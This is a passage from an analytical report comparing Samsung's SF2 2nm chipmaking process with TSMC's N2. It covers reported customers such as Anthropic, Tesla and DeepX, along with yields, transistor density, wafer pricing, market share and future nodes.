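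DeepX, a South Korean start-up, planned to use the same 2nm process for its DX-M2, a chip for running AI models on devices rather than in data centres. Electrek reports that the chip is designed to run models with up to 100 billion parameters on 5 watts. The postponed multi-project wafer run delayed DeepX too. Mass production had been due in the second quarter of 2027, but quality testing will now begin in the third quarter at the earliest and full-scale sales in the fourth. Such a delay is harder for a start-up than for Tesla, which can sell cars with AI4 or TSMC's version of AI5 in the meantime.

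### Anthropic and Broadcom

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, could become Samsung's most important 2nm customer for data-centre chips. It is reportedly working on an inference chip, which runs AI models that have already been trained.

The first reports, in early July 2026, described only talks. *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the project was at an early stage and that Anthropic had not committed to a design. *앤스로픽, 삼성전자 2나노 검토…AI 칩 생산 논의* (박, 2026) added, citing the US publication The Information, that Anthropic was considering the 2nm process.

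Less than two weeks later, *Samsung Reportedly Lands Anthropic as Foundry Customer* (Zafar, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said Samsung had secured a contract. That is very fast for a company without a settled design. Both accounts could be true if the contract covers development or reserves capacity and the production order comes later. In August, *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs* (Martindale, 2026) still described Samsung's role as reported.

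In October, HardverFokusz.hu's *Samsung 2nm-es chippel erősít az Anthropic* (2026) reported that the chip is being designed by Broadcom, an American company that helps other firms turn their ideas for custom processors into finished designs. The first production run will reportedly be about 200,000 units, made in South Korea with I-Cube packaging. The article lists a speed of 4,000 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second, a power rating of 1,300 watts, and 192 or 288 GB of HBM3E memory. It cites no source for any of this. HBM3E is a generation older than HBM4 and would be a surprising choice for an accelerator that has yet to enter production, so the specification may be outdated or wrong.

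An order for 200,000 chips would be small compared with Tesla's. If each chip contains one 4 cm² die and 43% of the dies are usable, as in the earlier example with spare circuits, Samsung would need about 3,300 wafers. With two dies per chip, it would need about 6,500, less than half the initial monthly volume reported for Tesla. The order would matter more as proof that Samsung can make a large data-centre accelerator on 2nm.

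Samsung's direct customer may be Broadcom rather than Anthropic, because a company that designs a custom chip for another often buys the wafers from the foundry itself. On 20 October, Liang still called Broadcom's 2nm orders "potential". Samsung has not confirmed any contract with Anthropic, and it declined to discuss customers in July, when reports about Anthropic were circulating. The evidence suggests that the project is real and that Samsung is the leading candidate to make the chip, but a binding production order is unproven.

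### Google and Amazon

Press reports have also linked Google and Amazon to Samsung's 2nm process, at an earlier stage than Anthropic. Google's talks concern the input/output die of a future TPU, the company's own AI accelerator. This die moves data between the computing dies and the rest of the system. Winning this order would bring Samsung into an important AI product, but Google would not be relying on Samsung for the computing dies, which do most of the mathematical work and largely determine the TPU's performance.

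The other reported talks concern server processors for Amazon and Google, which are general-purpose chips that run cloud software and manage the work of AI accelerators. Production would not start before 2028, so both companies have time to choose another foundry. A shortage of capacity at TSMC gives them a reason to talk to Samsung even if they would prefer to stay with TSMC.

Samsung has given some indirect support to such reports. According to Kwon, it told investors in October that the number of its 2nm orders would more than double in 2026, and that new orders were coming mainly from high-performance computing customers, including large hyperscalers. Hyperscalers are companies that run very large cloud data centres, such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Samsung did not name any of them. Its order figure counts projects rather than wafers, so a small chip for a start-up adds as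 much to the total as Tesla's AI6.

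## How close is SF2 to TSMC's N2?

Samsung kept pace with TSMC on timing at 2nm, but SF2 appears to trail N2 in power use, transistor density and yield, and Samsung is far behind in volume. The yield gap has probably narrowed since the 3nm generation, while the gaps in density and market share have grown.

| Measure | Samsung | TSMC | Gap since 3nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2nm volume production | Late 2025 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Still small |
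| First 2nm phones | Early 2026 | Autumn 2026, with new iPhones | Samsung moved ahead |
| Claimed power saving over own 3nm process | 8% | 25–30% | Widened, on these figures |
| Estimated transistors per mm² | 231 million | 313 million | Probably widened |
| Reported yield | 40% to nearly 60% | 65–75% | Probably narrowed |
| Foundry market share, second quarter of 2026 | 5.9% | 72.5% | Widened |
| Next full node | 2029 | 2028 | Widened |

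### Schedule

The two companies began 2nm production within about three months of each other. Samsung reportedly started in late September 2025. TSMC stated on its website that N2 had entered volume production in the fourth quarter, according to Tom's Hardware. At 3nm, Samsung started in June 2022, about six months before TSMC.

Finished products are a better test than production announcements, because a company can declare volume production while making very few wafers. Samsung started 3nm production early, but TSMC's 3nm process reached phone buyers in the iPhone 15 Pro in September 2023, nearly two years before the Exynos 2500 appeared in a Samsung phone.

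TechInsights describes Samsung's Exynos 2600 as the first 2nm phone processor on the market. TSMC's 2nm revenue began only in the second quarter of 2026, as Apple's suppliers prepared for new iPhones, according to TrendForce figures reported in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (蘇, 2026). Part of Samsung's lead comes from phone release schedules. Galaxy S phones go on sale early in the year and iPhones usually in September, so chips from processes that start in the same quarter can reach buyers half a year apart.

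### Stated gains and density

TSMC compares N2 with N3E, the second version of its 3nm process. N2 is 10–15% faster at the same power, or uses 25–30% less power at the same speed. Tom's Hardware reports a density gain of 15% for a mixed chip and up to 20% for logic alone. SemiWiki notes that TSMC defines a mixed chip as 50% logic, 30% memory and 20% analog circuits. If those shares refer to area, the memory and analog parts together shrink by about 9%, so an AI chip with a lot of on-chip memory would gain less density than one made mostly of logic.

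Samsung's latest figures put SF2's improvement over SF3 at 5% in performance, 8% in power efficiency and 5% in area. TSMC reports much larger gains for N2, but each company measures against its own 3nm process. If SF3 were far better than TSMC's N3E, SF2 could still be ahead of N2 despite its smaller gains.

The percentages can still show how the gap changed. Let r be the density of SF3 divided by that of N3E. Then

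SF2 density / N2 density ≈ r × 1.05 / 1.15 ≈ 0.91r

Regardless of where Samsung stood at 3nm, its position relative to TSMC has worsened by about 9% in density, 5–9% in speed and 23–31% in power. These results depend on Samsung's 2025 figures. With its 2023 figures of 12% for performance and 25% for power, the gaps in speed and power would be roughly unchanged from 3nm. Each company chooses its own test circuits and voltages, so the results are approximate at best.

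SF2P could make up most of what SF2 lost relative to TSMC. 鲍 reports that SF2P offers 12% more performance, 25% less power and an 8% smaller area than SF2, while Samsung claimed 15% more speed and 26% less power in July 2026. Combined with Samsung's claims for SF2 over SF3, these figures imply that SF2P would have about 18–21% more speed, 31–32% less power and 14% higher density than SF3. TSMC claims 18% more speed, 36% less power and 15% higher density for N2P over N3E. N2P is an improved N2 with the same design rules, and TSMC expects most 2nm customers to choose it. If both companies meet their claims, SF2P would trail N2P by about as much as SF3 trailed N3E.

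陳 (2026) estimates in *三雄爭霸* that N2 has about 313 million transistors per square millimetre and SF2 about 231 million, which would make N2 35% denser. Working backwards with the companies' own percentages suggests that TSMC's lead was roughly 20% at 3nm. 陳 names no source for the estimates and gives none for memory cells, so they are better evidence that N2 is denser than of how much denser it is. A market report in TechNews' *三星 2 奈米仍落後台積電 N2P，Exynos 2700 以新散熱技術補強性能* (2026) also put Samsung's 2nm process behind N2P in power, performance and area.

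### Tests of phone chips

鲍 reports that some tests outside Korea found that the Exynos 2600 drew more power than Qualcomm's latest Snapdragon on the same task. The Snapdragon is a 3nm chip, and TSMC wrote that its 3nm processes powered the most advanced smartphones of that period. The result is awkward for Samsung because a 2nm process should give the Exynos an advantage, all else being equal.

The two chips differ in more than their manufacturing process. Qualcomm designs its own processor cores, while Samsung uses Arm's, and the graphics processors are also different. MediaTek's Dimensity 9500 would be a closer comparison to Samsung's chip, since it combines Arm cores of the same generation with TSMC's 3nm process. Higher power also doesn't always mean higher energy use, because energy is power multiplied by time. A chip that draws 10% more power but finishes 10% sooner uses about the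 same amount of energy.

Packaging also makes the two processes harder to compare. Samsung added a copper block to the Exynos 2600 that lowers the chip's thermal resistance by 30%, according to 鲍. A chip's temperature rise is roughly its power multiplied by its thermal resistance, so the processor can dissipate about 43% more power at the same temperature. It can therefore hold high speeds for longer, which improves its benchmark results without making SF2 itself more efficient.

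The tests are weak evidence about the process on its own, but they fit the modest gains Samsung now claims for SF2. They suggest that SF2 is closer in efficiency to TSMC's best 3nm process than to N2.

The new iPhones allow a comparison between two 2nm chips, but Apple designs its own cores, so the result would again reflect both design and process. The Exynos 2700, Samsung's next phone processor, may not give a clear answer either, since TechNews reports that Samsung is adding new cooling technology to make up for weaknesses in the process. Measurements of single transistors would separate process from design. TechInsights has made them for the Exynos 2600, and the same measurements on an N2 phone chip would allow the cleanest comparison.

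### Tesla's AI5 as a test

Samsung and TSMC both make Tesla's AI5 processor, but TSMC's version uses a 3nm process, according to Jin (2026), in *Новейшие чипы Tesla, которые должны превзойти все ожидания, выпускаются Samsung и TSMC*. Comparing the two versions would therefore mean comparing Samsung's 2nm generation with the TSMC generation before N2.

It could still be informative because the two versions share an architecture, which removes most of the design differences that spoil the phone tests. Tesla will probably want both versions to run the same software at the same speed, so any difference should appear in power, die size and yield. If Samsung's version were no more efficient than TSMC's, SF2's successors would be at least a generation behind N2.

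Outsiders may have to wait for such measurements. IT之家's *三星已完成特斯拉AI5芯片流片，将采用2nm工艺在得州工厂量产* (2026) reports that AI5 will go first into Tesla's Optimus robots and computing clusters, which are harder to buy and take apart than a phone. Tesla will later use both companies' 2nm processes, Samsung's for AI6 and TSMC's for AI6.5, but AI6.5 is an improved design, so comparing those two chips will not isolate the difference between the processes either.

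### Yield and price

TSMC's own public figure for N2 yield is for small blocks of test memory. In April 2025 the company reported an average yield above 90% on 256-megabit blocks, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm N2 process node enters production this year*. If a block covers 7 mm², an assumed but realistic size, a 90% yield corresponds to about 1.5 defects per cm² in the simple model used earlier for SF2, and a 1 cm² die would yield only 22%. A 99% yield on the block would give 87% on the same die. Because "above 90%" could mean either, the figure doesn't show how many phone or AI chips would work. It is even less informative because the memory has spare rows that can replace faulty ones.

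陳 puts product yield at 65–75% for N2 and 40–50% for SF2. The SF2 range is lower than most other 2026 reports, including ChosunBiz's figure of nearly 60% later the same month. With ChosunBiz's figure, the gap shrinks from 15–35 percentage points to 5–15. A gap of about 15 points is a central estimate, but it is rough because none of these reports gives matching die sizes.

That is probably a smaller gap than at 3nm, given the low yields reported for Samsung's process.

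Price can offset some of the difference. 鲍 reports that TSMC charges about $30,000 for a 2nm wafer, 50% more than for a 3nm one, and gives no discounts even to its largest customers. Suppose Samsung charges $20,000, as in the earlier cost example, and yields on a 1 cm² die are 55% at Samsung and 70% at TSMC. The silicon for a working die would then cost $57 at Samsung and $67 at TSMC. For a 4 cm² AI chip with spare circuits, it would cost about $325 at Samsung and $313 at TSMC. Samsung would be cheaper for a phone chip, and the two would be roughly level for a large accelerator. N2's higher density would favour TSMC for the accelerator, because the same circuits would fit on a smaller die.

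New processes are costly for TSMC too, but it can absorb the expense and still earn large profits. On its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the company said it expected the N2 ramp to cut its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of the year. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) reports that the margin fell only from 67.7% to 66.4% in the third quarter as 2nm shipments grew.

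### Capacity, market share and profit

One TSMC plant was already processing 20,000 2nm wafers a month in July 2026, according to *TSMC’s 2nm Production Is In Full Swing* (Sohail, 2026). In September, the Chinese site that published 鲍's article reported that TSMC was aiming for 120,000 a month by the end of the year. Samsung's capacity goal for Taylor is about 50,000, with full mass production in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware, which also reports that Samsung will install SF2P+ there, a later version than SF2P.

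N2 rose from 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter to 8% in the third, according to *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%* (黃, 2026). TSMC's total revenue in the third quarter was $46.7 billion, so N2 brought in at most $3.7 billion, about as much as Samsung's entire foundry business earned in the second quarter. At $30,000 a wafer, N2's revenue equals at most about 41,000 wafers a month, well below TSMC's year-end target.

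TrendForce put that quarter's foundry revenue at almost $40.2 billion for TSMC and $3.26 billion for Samsung. The ratio is more than 12 to 1, slightly higher than the 11 to 1 Tom's Hardware gave in August. TSMC's 72.5% market share was a record, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung's revenue rose 1.8%, but its share slipped to 5.9% because competitors grew faster. China's largest foundry, SMIC, was close behind at 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). When Samsung launched its 3nm process in mid-2022, TrendForce had put Samsung's share at about 16% and TSMC's at about 53%.

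These shares cover all processes and lag behind orders. Tesla's chips, for instance, will add little to Samsung's revenue before 2027. Even so, 蘇 attributes Samsung's second-quarter growth to higher prices and orders for HBM base dies, the logic chips at the bottom of the memory stacks used in AI accelerators. In *TSMC's 2nm lead widens, Intel 14A slips beyond 2030*, Chang (2026) reports a similar view from analyst Luke Lin, who said that demand for the latest HBM was filling Samsung's 4nm lines while TSMC's lead at 2nm was growing.

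Samsung's foundry has lost billions of dollars a year since 2022. In June, Farooqui (2026) reported in *Samsung Foundry could finally return to profit after four years* that the foundry could make a profit in the third quarter, earlier than previously expected. Samsung publishes no separate accounts for the foundry that would confirm this forecast. TSMC's net profit in the same quarter was NT$763 billion, or 51% of its revenue.

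### The next nodes

TSMC plans to follow N2P with A16, which moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer. It aims to have A16 ready for production in 2026, though 陳 gives late 2026 to 2027 for N2P and A16. TSMC expects A16 to run 8–10% faster than N2P or use 15–20% less power. Samsung's equivalent, SF2Z, has no firm date.

TSMC's next full node is A14, due in volume production in 2028. On the July call, chief executive C.C. Wei said A14 would use 25–30% less power than N2 at the same speed and fit nearly 20% more circuitry into the same area. Test memory on A14 was already yielding close to 90%. TSMC has scheduled two further versions, A13 and A12, for 2029, when Samsung now plans to begin 1.4nm production. TSMC still takes about three years between full nodes, while Samsung's interval has grown from three years to four.

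### Why customers are turning to Samsung

Samsung may be winning new 2nm orders because its process has improved, or because TSMC has no spare capacity and customers want a second supplier or production in the United States.

Preferred Networks placed its order in July 2024, more than a year before SF2 entered production. Tesla signed in July 2025, when SF2's yield was only about 30%, according to ChosunBiz. Neither company could have based its decision on proven results from SF2, although Samsung may have shown them test data and a credible plan. Musk's public remarks about the contract focused on the Texas factory and Tesla's role in improving its output.

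The reports about Anthropic, Google and Amazon fit the first explanation better, because they date from 2026, after yields had passed 50%. But they also coincide with TSMC's shortage. In January 2026, TSMC told investors that its own wafer supply was the main bottleneck for AI, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. By July, Wei called the gap between demand and supply "so big" and expected strong demand until about 2029 or 2030. Industry sources told ChosunBiz that customers had booked N2 capacity through 2028.

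AMD has turned to Samsung because Apple and Nvidia had already reserved TSMC's most advanced capacity, according to a Nikkei Asia report summarised in TechSpot's *Samsung's foundry is booming as TSMC struggles with demand*. Samsung is rumoured to have won orders for some of AMD's future server processors on SF2P. However, Overclock3D's *TSMC starts N2 volume production, starting its 2nm era* reports that AMD has confirmed N2 for its Venice server processors and MI450 AI accelerators. If the rumour is right, AMD is adding a supplier while keeping important products at TSMC. TechSpot also reports that some companies that used only TSMC are approaching Samsung to hedge against global uncertainty.

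American production helps explain why Tesla chose Samsung, but TSMC will have that advantage too. In July 2026, TSMC announced another $100 billion investment in Arizona, including several factories for 2nm and later processes.

When an analyst asked Wei about customers moving to Samsung, he said the switch takes about five years because customers have to learn the technology, make test chips and prepare capacity. Wei has an interest in discouraging them, but the long preparation could also help Samsung, because a customer that has already adapted a design to SF2P has a reason to stay after TSMC's shortage ends.

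The shortage better explains most of the interest in 2026, and better yields let Samsung benefit from it. Qualcomm is still negotiating over yield and pricing, which suggests that the improvement is not yet enough on its own. Samsung expects to have four times as many foundry customers by 2029 (Farooqui, 2026, *Samsung expects to quadruple its foundry customers by 2029*). But by then TSMC's new factories may have eased the shortage, which would give customers less reason to accept a weaker process.
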